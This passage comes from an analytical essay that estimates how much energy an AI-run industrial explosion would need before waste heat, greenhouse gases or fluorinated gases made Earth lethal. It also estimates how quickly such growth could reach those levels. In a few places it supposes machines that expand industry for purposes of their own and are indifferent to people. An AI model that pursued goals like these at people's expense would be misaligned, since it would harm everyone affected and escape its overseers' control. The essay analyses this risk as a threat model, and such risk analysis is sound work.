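Now let T₀ be the temperature without waste heat and ΔT the warming that waste heat causes. Dividing the equation with waste heat by the equation without it, and taking the fourth root, gives the formula:

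ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

The fraction 4Q/((1 − A)S) is the waste heat divided by the 238 W/m² of sunlight that Earth absorbs. Because σ and τ cancel out, the formula doesn't require a value for the strength of the greenhouse effect, but it does assume that this strength stays the same as the planet warms.

According to the formula, today's 0.04 W/m² of waste heat warms Earth by about 0.01 K, or about 0.03 K with climate feedbacks. That is too little for waste heat to be a main cause of the warming since the 19th century, although Arnold cites a 2009 paper in which Nordell and Gervet attributed 74% of that warming to it.

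We can also use the formula to find the power that would cause a given warming. Warming of 12 K would raise the average surface temperature by 4.17%, from 288 K to 300 K. The surface would radiate 17.7% more heat, because 1.0417 to the fourth power is 1.177. Machines would therefore have to supply 17.7% of 238 W/m², or 42 W/m². Over Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres, that is about 21,500 TW, roughly 1,000 times present energy use.

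The table does the same for other temperatures. Its last two columns allow for feedbacks by using a climate sensitivity of 0.77 K of warming per W/m², which corresponds to the best estimate of 3 K for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The temperatures at which the last refuge would be lost come from the earlier rough guess.

| Warming | Likely effect | Power without feedbacks | Multiple of present use | Power with feedbacks | Multiple of present use |
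|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Possible collapse of food webs | 10,000 TW | 500 | 4,000 TW | 200 |
| 12 K | Large regions lethal outdoors | 21,500 TW | 1,100 | 8,000 TW | 400 |
| 15–30 K | Last outdoor refuge lost | 27,000–59,000 TW | 1,400–3,000 | 10,000–20,000 TW | 500–1,000 |
| 42 K | Oceans start to escape into space | 88,000 TW | 4,400 | 28,000 TW | 1,400 |

Earth would become uninhabitable in the strict sense somewhere in the third row, and later still if people could live in cooled shelters.

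### Why neither set of figures is exact

Balbi and Lingam's formula holds the greenhouse effect and the albedo fixed, but warming would add water vapour, which would lower τ, and melt ice, which would lower A. If τ fell from 0.61 to 0.55 by the time the planet had warmed by 12 K, 16 W/m² of waste heat would hold it there, compared with 42 W/m² if τ stayed the same. The lower figures in the table are therefore more realistic, at least for the first few degrees.

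But these figures depend on climate sensitivity, which scientists know only roughly. Across the IPCC's likely range of sensitivity, 12 K of warming would take between 6,000 and 9,500 TW. Older estimates of sensitivity imply more power. Budyko's 1.1 °C for each 1% change in sunlight implies about 13,000 TW. Arnold multiplies Döpel's feedback-free result by 1.5 to get 0.41 K for each W/m², which implies 15,000 TW, but he regards this as a lower limit on the warming, so the power needed could be lower.

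Multiplying by a fixed sensitivity also assumes that the twelfth degree of warming takes as much extra heat as the first. Heat loss rises with the fourth power of temperature, so later degrees should take more. But a very humid atmosphere blocks much of the extra infrared from a hotter surface, so they might take less. Nobody has measured how these effects balance at 12 K of warming, and at 42 K the linear estimate is little more than a guess.

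The one comparison of Balbi and Lingam's formula with a detailed climate model is of limited help. In Flanner's scenario for 2100, waste heat is about 1.2 W/m² in the continental United States and western Europe. For that much heat, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming and the climate model gives 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, but they apply a formula for the whole planet to two regions that exchange heat with their surroundings, and the heating is less than a tenth of the lethal level.

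Arnold applied his sensitivity to the worldwide average of 0.19 W/m² and got only 0.08 °C of warming, far below the warming in Flanner's simulation. He thought the different rates of warming over land and sea could not explain the gap. But most of the gap disappears if we use the 1.2 W/m² released in the industrial regions, which gives about 0.5 °C with the same sensitivity.

The machines' location would therefore matter as well as their total heat output. If they released all their heat on land, which covers about 30% of the planet, a global average of 16 W/m² would mean more than 50 W/m² on land. Winds would carry much of it away, but industrial regions would still become lethal before others, so people might survive longer far from the factories. However, machines are easier to cool in cold air, so a machine economy might build in the polar and mountain regions where the last people would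 otherwise take refuge.

Ecosystems might also fail suddenly at some lower level of heating. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), an essay that applies the waste-heat limit to AI, warns that Earth could absorb less heat than a linear estimate implies before an abrupt collapse, but it gives no number for that limit. It also says that Earth already sheds heat at close to its maximum rate, which is wrong at present temperatures because a warmer surface would radiate more.

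Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will offset its own heat by making the rest of the economy more efficient, for example by finding better routes for ships. This could work while AI is a small part of the economy, but it could not offset the heat from growth on the scale in the table, because eliminating all the energy people now use would save only 20 TW.

### Why the source of energy matters

Using coal, oil, gas and uranium adds new heat to Earth's surface, because their energy would otherwise have stayed stored for a very long time. The same is true of the hydrogen in a fusion reactor. Flanner and colleagues explain that wind turbines and dams add no new heat, because the energy of moving air and falling water would have turned into heat anyway. Geothermal plants add some by bringing heat out of the ground faster than it would rise by itself.

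Mullan and Haqq-Misra count biomass as non-solar energy, but Arnold, citing Budyko, says it is a mistake to treat wood like fossil fuel. Arnold is right as long as trees grow back, since a tree's energy comes from recent sunlight and would have become heat anyway when the tree rotted.

A machine's efficiency matters much less than its energy source, because the useful work it does soon becomes heat too. Flanner and colleagues estimate that the planet absorbs 99.9% of even the light from an LED lamp. Better processors would let a machine economy do more computing per watt, but they would not increase the total power it could use without overheating the planet.

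Solar panels need a separate calculation. The sunlight that falls on them would have reached Earth in any case, so they add heat only if they absorb light that would otherwise have gone back to space. If panels with albedo Aₛ cover a share f of the planet, Balbi and Lingam write the extra heat as:

Qₛ = (S/4) × f × (A − Aₛ)

Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate the power that solar panels collect, averaged over Earth's surface, as P = (S/4) × f × (1 − Aₛ), where S is the solar constant, f is the fraction of the planet the panels cover and Aₛ is the fraction of sunlight they reflect. For perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the power collected, compared with 100% for nuclear power. On the same assumptions, they find that a solar-powered civilisation could use 69,000 TW before Earth warmed by 12 K, about three times as much as one that ran on other sources. Its panels would have to cover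 about 40% of the planet.

Heating from solar panels on the ground also has a limit. A completely black Earth would absorb all 340 W/m² of the sunlight reaching it and, without feedbacks, warm by about 27 K. Panels on the ground could not heat the planet beyond that, though a planet covered in them would have no room for people. Panels in space could exceed the limit by sending power to the surface from sunlight that would have missed Earth. Chaisson treats this power as new heat, like heat from a reactor.

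The model tends to overestimate how much real panels would heat the Earth, because it gives the surfaces they replace the whole planet's albedo of 0.3. The National Academies' *Forging the Future of Space Science* (2010) explains that white surfaces such as cloud tops send light back, so much of the light that Earth reflects never reaches the ground. Panels would replace only the ground, which is usually darker than the clouds above it. The model also greatly overestimates the electricity, because it counts all the light that the panels absorb as usable power. Chaisson puts the efficiency of the panels of his day at under 20% and the absolute limit at about 70%.

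To see how these errors combine, suppose panels cover a tenth of Earth's surface. They reflect 5% of the light that reaches them, while the ground they cover reflected 25%. About half of the sunlight above the atmosphere, or 170 W/m², reaches the ground, and the panels absorb an extra 20% of it. Averaged over the planet, the extra heat is 3.4 W/m², well below the 8.5 W/m² that Balbi and Lingam's formula gives. If the panels turn 20% of the light into electricity, they supply about 1,700 TW, which is also 3.4 W/m² averaged over the planet.

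In this example, each watt of solar electricity adds one watt of heat to the planet. It could add more over pale desert and almost none over dark forest or open sea. A power station that turned 37% of its fuel's energy into electricity, Chaisson's average for the world, would release 2.7 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, including the heat from using it. Solar power therefore still adds less heat than nuclear power, but the difference is smaller than in the simple model if the panels stand on bright ground.

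The warming in this example would also be far from lethal. Panels covering an area equal to a third of all land would add 3.4 W/m², which would warm the planet by about 1 K without feedbacks and 2.6 K with them. A machine economy that ran on solar panels would probably take over people's farmland before it made Earth too hot for them. Lethal waste heat is mainly a danger of nuclear power, especially fusion.

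### Boiling the oceans

People who worry about AI sometimes say it would boil the oceans. Centauri Dreams' *Five Billion Years of Solitude* (2013) describes a more extreme outcome, in which fusion power grows until its heat evaporates the seas and melts the crust into "glowing slag".

The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water. Heating that water from its average of roughly 4 °C to boiling point would take about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam would take about six times as much. The total is close to 4 × 10²⁷ joules. A machine economy that produced as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, about 120,000 TW or 6,000 times present human energy use, would take around 1,000 years to supply that much energy.

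That assumes all the heat stays in the water, but the surface would radiate more as it warmed. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a planet with that much waste heat would settle at about 54 K above today's average, or just under 70 °C, so the sea would never boil. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives a similar figure of about 50 K for a power supply as large as the sunlight arriving at Earth, and calls the result "essentially uninhabitable". By the same formula, holding the surface at 100 °C would take about 220,000 TW. Feedbacks could greatly reduce the power needed, because vapour from a hot ocean would trap heat and might start a runaway greenhouse effect.

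Either way, people would die centuries before the oceans boiled away. A few per cent of the power needed to boil them would make large regions lethal. Boiling the oceans is physically possible, but the phrase is misleading because it makes the danger sound much more remote than it is.

An online discussion of the phrase includes an estimate for microscopic machines that use 10 kW per kilogram. According to the estimate, 16 kg of them for each of 10 billion people would release enough heat to melt the polar ice caps, and boiling the oceans would take only "a couple more orders of magnitude". The machines would use 1,600 TW in total (160 kW per person), about 80 times humanity's energy use today. Spread over the planet, that is 3.1 W/m², slightly more than the present forcing from greenhouse gases. It would cause about 1 K of warming without feedbacks and 2.4 K with them.

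Such warming would melt a lot of ice, but slowly. Melting all the polar ice would take about 10²⁵ joules, or 200 years of the machines' output if all of it went into the ice. Most of the heat would go elsewhere, so the melting would more likely take thousands of years. A hundred times as many machines would produce 160,000 TW, more than all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and the sea might well boil eventually. With feedbacks, about 80 kg of machines per person would warm the planet by 12 K. By these estimates, little machinery of this kind would be needed, but nobody has built any, and the estimates leave out where the machines would get their energy.

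### How the oceans delay the warming

The temperatures given so far are the ones Earth would eventually reach. The oceans warm slowly, and over 90% of the heat from global warming goes into them, according to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research. They are still warming in response to the greenhouse gases already in the air. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist, estimates that Earth takes in about 500 TW more than it sends back to space, which is 25 times all human energy use.

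The delay depends on how deep into the oceans the heat goes. At 8,000 TW, warming the top 100 metres by 1 K would take about seven months, so the surface would need at least seven years to warm by 12 K. Warming the oceans down to the sea floor would take 22 years for 1 K and more than 250 years for 12 K. Much of the surface warming would happen within a decade or two, and the rest over centuries as heat mixed into the deep water. Land would warm faster than the sea.

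A delay of a few years would hardly matter if the economy grew slowly, but it would matter if waste heat doubled every year. By the time waste heat reached 8,000 TW, the machines would have released only enough heat in total to warm the top 100 metres of the oceans by about 2.5 K, even if none of it escaped. People would be living with a few degrees of warming when the power in use was already enough to cause 12 K eventually, if sustained. That power would double again within a year.

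Waste heat would end when the machines stopped. The land would start to cool immediately and the sea surface would cool over the following years, but warm deep water would slow the last part of the recovery.

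## How fast AI-run industry could reach that level

World energy use grows by about 2% a year. At that pace, it would take more than 300 years to reach 8,000 TW, the level at which waste heat would probably make large regions lethal. Some researchers think an economy in which machines could build more machines without human labour would get there in a decade or two. They call this very fast growth in physical production an industrial explosion.

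### Why machine labour would speed up growth

A company today can build a second factory but cannot manufacture people to staff it, and extra machines are of little use without more workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder says this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

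He considers what would happen if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because remote work such as engineering and animation already requires spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them.

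Factories could then produce workers in the form of robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy could put most of its output into more factories, power stations and robots, and each round of building would make the next one larger.

### Binder's estimate from industry data

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables cover 402 American industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

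John von Neumann, a mathematician, worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. Binder explains the calculation in a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It rests on one balance:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel, and Dx replaces equipment that wears out. K is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. The balance leaves nothing for people to consume, so g is the maximum growth rate.

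Suppose an economy has only one industry, which produces $100 of goods a year, uses up $45 of them in production and spends $10 replacing worn equipment. It can add the remaining $45 to its equipment. If it already owns $80 of equipment, it grows at a rate of 45/80, or 0.56 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles in 0.69/0.56, or 1.2 years. These invented numbers give the same growth rate that Binder finds for the real tables after adding the cost of robots and computers.

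He then changes the assumptions. If all plants ran around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, output would double in about 11 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling would take about two years at today's working hours. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years, and without fossil fuels it is closer to two years than one. If people consumed half of the output, output would double in 20 months. One version combines round-the-clock operation, more expensive mining and fuel, construction delays and some consumption, and gives 2.2 years. His results therefore fit a doubling time of about two years better than the one year in his headline, at least with today's production methods.

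AI-run industry might grow faster with other methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that a steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, a trade-off that would be worthwhile if robots were cheap. Using older methods and shorter-lived equipment and eliminating offices could together cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. He calls these changes a grab bag, each with its own uncertainties.

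The economy could not start growing this fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery is about 1% of American output now and would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change industry by industry. In this model, machinery and metals output doubles in months, but power generation grows the slowest of the key industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. If half of output is reinvested and the construction delay is half a year, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

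### Forethought's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar result in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe the work as a rough research note. They used two methods to estimate how long it would take to double the number of robots.

Davidson and Hadshar first compared what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its physical capital, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

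For the other method, they imagined a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, and a robot population that doubled every year would have to pay for its factories far sooner. That raises the doubling time to one or two years. If AI did the thinking labour for free, robots would cost less and the doubling time would fall to about a year. The two methods agree well, but both use market prices to measure how fast machines could copy themselves. Elsewhere in the note, they put the first doubling at "a few years".

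Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up from there. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times, and if robots became twice as easy to make, their number would grow twice as fast. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines too. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a 400-fold increase would take about five years, compared with nearly nine at a constant growth rate.

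They also estimate that Earth could support 100 trillion robots, using 10,000 TW, if the robots were as efficient as human bodies and ran on 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet. This limit is based on energy supply and does not account for heat. Producing that much power with reactors instead of sunlight would exceed the level at which large regions become lethal.

### Years to each threshold

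The table starts from today's 20 TW and assumes steady growth in energy use. The thresholds come from the heat balance in the previous section.

| Threshold | Doublings | At 2% a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 TW: large regions lethal, with feedbacks | 8.6 | 300 years | 17 years | 9 years |
| 21,500 TW: large regions lethal, without feedbacks | 10 | 350 years | 20 years | 10 years |
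| 59,000 TW: last outdoor refuge lost, highest estimate | 11.5 | 400 years | 23 years | 12 years |

Balbi and Lingam quote Budyko's forecast of less than 200 years, which assumed that energy use would keep growing at the faster rate of the 1960s, about 5% a year.

The uncertainty about the lethal level hardly matters if growth is fast. The highest figure in the table is more than seven times the lowest, but if the machines' energy use doubled every year, it would grow from the lowest to the highest in three years. The growth rate matters much more, but even if doubling took ten years, energy use would reach 8,000 TW in less than a century.

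The times in the fast columns are counted from when machines can do all the work of running and expanding industry, which has not happened yet. Growth would also be slower at first. On Binder's schedule, the first two doublings of energy use take 6.6 years. If each later doubling took one to two years, reaching 8,000 TW would take 13 to 20 years in total. His figures are for the United States, which uses about a sixth of the world's energy. If only American industry grew this way, it would need between two and three more doublings to reach the same total. Because the oceans warm slowly, the resulting temperatures would be reached some years after the power use that caused them.

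Energy use might also grow more slowly than output, as it does now, but halving the energy needed per unit of output would delay reaching a threshold only by the time output takes to double. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### The extreme case of self-copying nanomachines

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) considered growth far faster than any factory could manage. He used "ecophagy" to mean microscopic robots eating the biosphere and turning it into copies of themselves. He thought the smallest plausible robot might copy itself in about 100 seconds, so in theory the robots could consume everything alive in about 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

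Heat is one limit on how fast self-replicating robots could convert living matter into more robots. Freitas assumed that rebuilding a kilogram of matter would take about 100 megajoules, nearly all of which would become heat. Living things contain very roughly 10¹⁵ kg of dry matter, so converting it all would release about 10²³ joules. If that took 10,000 seconds, the robots would release heat at 10 million TW, about 80 times the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight. If they released heat at 8,000 TW, the conversion would take about five months. A 20-month conversion would release about 2,000 TW, enough to warm the planet by about 3 K if it continued. Robots that worked faster would be hotter and easier to detect.

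Peter McCluskey objected that the robots would not need to convert everything at once. They could cut plants and animals into small pieces, which releases much less heat, and digest them later. He is right that the result for people would be the same, because they would lose their food long before the planet overheated. Freitas's limit restricts how fast the robots could multiply but offers little protection from them. Nobody has built such a robot, and an industrial explosion wouldn't need them.

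### Energy and materials

A power station yields no surplus energy until it has generated as much as was used to build it. If that takes P years, energy production cannot grow faster than 1/P a year, or double in less than 0.69 × P years. Binder calculates that it takes 1.6 years for solar power built with today's methods, counting everything that goes into the panels and their supply chains. Solar power therefore could not double in less than about 1.1 years, even if nothing else limited its growth.

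*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system that would repay the energy used to build it in about ten days, including storage and 1,000 km of power lines. Its panels are thin plastic films that unroll across the ground and last one year instead of 25. After adding factories, delays and transport, the paper estimates a doubling time of between ten days and a month. The design depends on a new kind of solar cell that nobody has deployed on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

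But even if these panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply only about 6,000 TW. Producing lethal waste heat would therefore require another energy source, most likely nuclear power. Binder thinks nuclear plants would be poor candidates for very fast growth because they are large and slow to build. At the costs he expects for 2030, an economy running on nuclear power would double in about 1.4 years, not counting construction delays.

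Fuel would also be a problem. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium releases about 80 million megajoules, so producing 8,000 TW would consume some 3 million tonnes a year. Known deposits hold roughly 8 million tonnes. Today's reactors split less than 1% of the uranium mined for them, and at that efficiency the deposits would last about a week. The machine economy would need either fusion or reactors that use nearly all their uranium, along with a way to extract more uranium from seawater. None of these exists at close to the necessary scale, and Binder's growth rates do not include the cost of developing them.

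Construction delays would matter more as growth sped up, because a half-built power station ties up equipment that could be making more equipment. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* says new power plants usually take several years to build and high-voltage lines seven to ten years or more, partly because of permits and lawsuits. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive. Binder replies that the physical work can go much faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and he thinks robots working day and night could put up most structures in three to six months.

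His series gives a formula for the effect of delay. If equipment waits L years before it produces anything, a growth rate of r falls to g, where g = r × e^(−gL). If everything took ten years to build, as the slower power lines do, the average wait would be about five years, because builders add materials gradually. A growth rate of 0.5 a year would then fall to 0.19, for a doubling time of 3.6 years, and reaching 8,000 TW would take about 31 years. At that original growth rate, today's slow construction would roughly triple the time needed to reach 8,000 TW, but it would not prevent an industrial explosion.

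Binder doesn't think a shortage of minerals would prevent one either. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on growth. Oil would run short after the economy had grown about fourfold, and he expects electricity to replace it. His detailed estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times today's size, but lethal heat would require one about 400 times today's size. Mines now produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. At 400 times that rate, the 1.5 billion tonnes in the resource estimates he uses would last about two months.

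Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that motors wound with aluminium are only about 1.3 times as large for the same output. A reader who discussed this with him estimated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Substitution could probably solve many of these problems, but Binder's tables would no longer describe an economy that made so many substitutions. He accepts that the assumption of unchanged technology would fail within a few doublings, and expects new technology to speed up growth.

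### Labour, chips and demand

Some tasks might be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the others could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. A 20-fold increase would bring energy use to 400 TW and warm the planet by about 0.6 K, which is not enough to cause lethal heat. By the same reasoning, energy use could reach 8,000 TW only if people had to do no more than one task in 400.

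Economists call an essential task that machines do badly a weak link, because it can hold back all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links would slow a growth explosion. They find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines in the United States has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The gains from past automation have therefore come mainly from replacing people, who improve slowly, with machines that improve quickly. This is a good reason to expect large gains from further automation, but those gains will be smaller if the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Binder says that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

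Advanced chips could be another bottleneck. Some of Binder's readers doubt that chipmakers could double production every year, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. He answers that computing would be a small share of all the equipment needed, and that the economy could make up for longer lead times by expanding the industry further. One reader replies that nobody can be sure extra spending would achieve this, and Binder admits that he has not investigated the question in detail.

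Slow adoption of AI would delay the start of this growth. Binder thinks a few years of delay would hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Regulation could also slow growth, but he expects at least one country to allow rapid growth.

A reader also asked who would buy all this output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At today's energy use per unit of output, a tenfold increase would bring the total to 200 TW, and the lethal level of 8,000 TW is 40 times that. Consumer demand therefore probably couldn't drive growth that far. Other readers suggested that rival states might keep building for an arms race, or machines for purposes of their own. In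 either case growth would depend on a motive, and input-output tables can't show whether that motive would exist. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on a forum made much the same criticism, that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

### How close robots are to doing the work

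According to Binder, robots in 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder thinks the main obstacle has been control rather than hardware, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But he says that current AI is not close to AGI, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

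The number of robots is small as well. Forethought reported in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and that the world's stock of robots of all kinds had taken six years to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. A machine economy would also have to run mines and repair reactors without people, which is much harder than folding laundry, before its growth could match the fast columns of the table.

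## Whether greenhouse gases or loss of oxygen would kill sooner

A machine economy would change the air as well as heat it, and some of those changes might kill people even if industry used far less than 8,000 TW, the level at which waste heat makes large regions lethal. Carbon dioxide and fluorinated gases would add to the warming, and a loss of ozone or oxygen would harm living things directly.

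### Burning all the fossil fuel

Worst-case studies often assume that people burn 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. That is near the low end of estimates for all the coal, oil and gas in the ground, and would take more than 500 years to burn at today's rate. In four detailed climate models, burning that much warms the planet by 6.4 to 9.5 °C and the Arctic by 14.7 to 19.5 °C, and rainfall in some regions more than quadruples. The IPCC's rule of about 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide gives 8 °C, which is within the models' range for the planet.

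Warming of that size could make some places lethal outdoors and collapse food webs, but it would fall short of the 12 K that makes large regions lethal, and well short of the 15 to 30 K that would probably leave nowhere people could survive outdoors. The Arctic figures make the region seem closer to the limit than it would be, because most of the extra warming there comes in winter. The carbon dioxide itself would not poison anyone, because its concentration would reach about 2,000 parts per million, five times today's level, and workplace rules commonly allow 5,000 for a full shift.

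Two things could make the warming much worse. In the simple cloud model that Kemp cites, low cloud decks break up at around 1,200 parts per million, which adds about 8 °C. If that is right, the total would be 14 to 18 °C, about the level at which the last refuges might start to disappear. There may also be more than 5,000 billion tonnes of fuel. Burning twice that amount would warm the planet by 13 to 19 °C if warming stayed proportional to the carbon burned. In some simple models, however, each further tonne adds less warming at such high levels. Much of the extra fuel also lies in seams so thin or deep that extracting it might take more energy than it yields.

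Fast growth would mainly make all this happen sooner. If burning increased by 2% a year, the 5,000 billion tonnes would last about 120 years. If it doubled every two years, they would last 15 years, and if it doubled every year, between eight and nine. The warming would lag behind the burning by a decade or two while the upper ocean heated up. With such fast growth, people and crops would have decades to adjust to a change that would otherwise take centuries. Binder thinks coal and gas could power an industrial explosion for much longer than oil, and that their effect on the climate would limit their use before supplies ran out. But if those running the economy didn't care about the climate, they would have a reason to burn coal and gas, since Binder's tables show slower growth without fossil fuels.

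The carbon dioxide would do far more harm than the heat of the fires. Zhang and Caldeira compared the two in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (2015). The carbon dioxide from burning a fuel traps more heat within two months than the burning released, and more than 100,000 times as much over its lifetime in the air. For a power plant that keeps running, the warming from its accumulated carbon dioxide exceeds the plant's own heat in less than half a year. The heat from all fossil fuel burning is now 1.71% of the forcing from the carbon dioxide that past burning left in the air.

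Very fast growth would narrow the gap between the heat from burning fuel and the warming from carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide takes time to build up. Suppose burning doubled every year and most of the fuel was coal, which yields about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. By the time the fuel ran out, the fires would be releasing about 4,400 TW of heat, or 9 W/m². The forcing from the carbon dioxide would be roughly 11 W/m² and would last much longer.

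Fossil fuel could not keep waste heat at a lethal level for long. The 5,000 billion tonnes hold about 300 times the energy that people now use in a year, enough to supply 8,000 TW for about ten months.

### Fluorinated gases

Fluorinated gases have no such ceiling on the warming they could cause, and far smaller amounts of them matter. The IPCC measures a gas's strength by its radiative efficiency, the forcing from each extra part per billion in the air. This is about 0.57 W/m² for sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment, 0.20 for nitrogen trifluoride, which chip makers use for cleaning, and 0.10 for carbon tetrafluoride, which chip plants and aluminium smelters emit, compared with about 0.000013 for carbon dioxide. The three fluorinated gases also last for centuries or longer, and carbon tetrafluoride lasts for some 50,000 years.

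In Scientific American, Vermeer gave RAND's estimate that a few hundred megatonnes of such gases would make Earth uninhabitable. A rough calculation suggests that this estimate is too low. Spread evenly through the atmosphere, 300 megatonnes would produce a forcing of 2 to 6.5 W/m², depending on the gas. At the climate sensitivity used earlier, 0.77 K per W/m², that would warm the planet by 1.5 to 5 K. Warming of 15 K would take 900 to 3,100 megatonnes, and probably more, because each gas absorbs only certain wavelengths and adding more has less effect once it already absorbs most of the radiation at those wavelengths.

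Vermeer's figure is still possible if the climate is unusually sensitive. If doubling carbon dioxide warms Earth by 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's very likely range, about 500 megatonnes of the strongest gas could cause 15 °C of warming. So these gases could make Earth uninhabitable, as Vermeer concludes, but the amount needed is probably several times what he says.

Present emissions are tiny by comparison. Atmospheric measurements imply that industry releases very roughly 30,000 tonnes a year of the longest-lived fluorinated gases. The chip industry's share is poorly known, and 10,000 tonnes is a generous guess. On that guess, if chip making grew a thousandfold and each chip caused as much pollution as now, chip plants would release 10 megatonnes a year. Without anyone intending it, their total emissions would reach 300 megatonnes in 30 years, and the 900 to 3,100 megatonnes that would threaten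 the last refuges in about 90 to 300 years.

In an economy made up mostly of computers, the gases from chip plants could become dangerous long before the waste heat did. If chip making grew a thousandfold and data centres grew with it, the data centres would draw 55 TW, less than three times humanity's present energy use, and their heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1 K.

Refrigerants are a larger source. Industry releases several hundred thousand tonnes of hydrofluorocarbons a year, mostly from cooling equipment. These gases typically last years or decades in the atmosphere rather than centuries, so emissions would have to continue to keep the planet warm. The IPCC puts their present forcing at about 0.04 W/m², roughly the same as today's waste heat. If leaks grew 500-fold and stayed at that level, the forcing would reach 20 W/m² within a few decades, enough for about 15 K of warming.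 Machines would need a lot of cooling, but most of today's refrigerant cools homes, cars and food, so its use might not grow in proportion to a machine economy.

All these figures assume that nobody tries to reduce emissions. Chip plants can destroy most of the gas in their exhaust before it escapes, and many already do. If they destroyed 99% of it, annual emissions would fall from 10 megatonnes to 100,000 tonnes, and reaching 300 megatonnes would take 3,000 years. Many cooling systems already run on ammonia, propane or carbon dioxide, which warm the planet little in the amounts that leak. Treaties also restrict some fluorinated gases. Supply would be another obstacle, because 300 megatonnes would contain roughly as much fluorine as the world's mines now produce in 50 years.

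Controlling these emissions costs little compared with a chip plant, so any government still able to regulate industry could probably prevent a lethal build-up. Machines indifferent to people would have less reason to spend even that much. They would have some reason to limit warming, because heat makes computers harder to cool, but each factory would suffer only a tiny share of the harm caused by its own gases.

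### Oxygen

In Critch's production web scenario, companies eventually use up the oxygen, but the air contains about 1,200,000 billion tonnes of it. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, along with the hydrogen in the same fuel, would consume about 17,000 billion tonnes of oxygen, or 1.4%. For someone at sea level, this would reduce the oxygen in each breath about as much as moving 120 metres uphill.

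People would not suffocate if all the world's plants died, either. Photosynthesis adds oxygen each year, but animals, fungi and bacteria use up almost exactly as much when they eat or break down what the plants made. If every plant and all the organic matter in soils rotted, the air would lose less than 1% of its oxygen. People would starve long before they noticed any change in their breathing.

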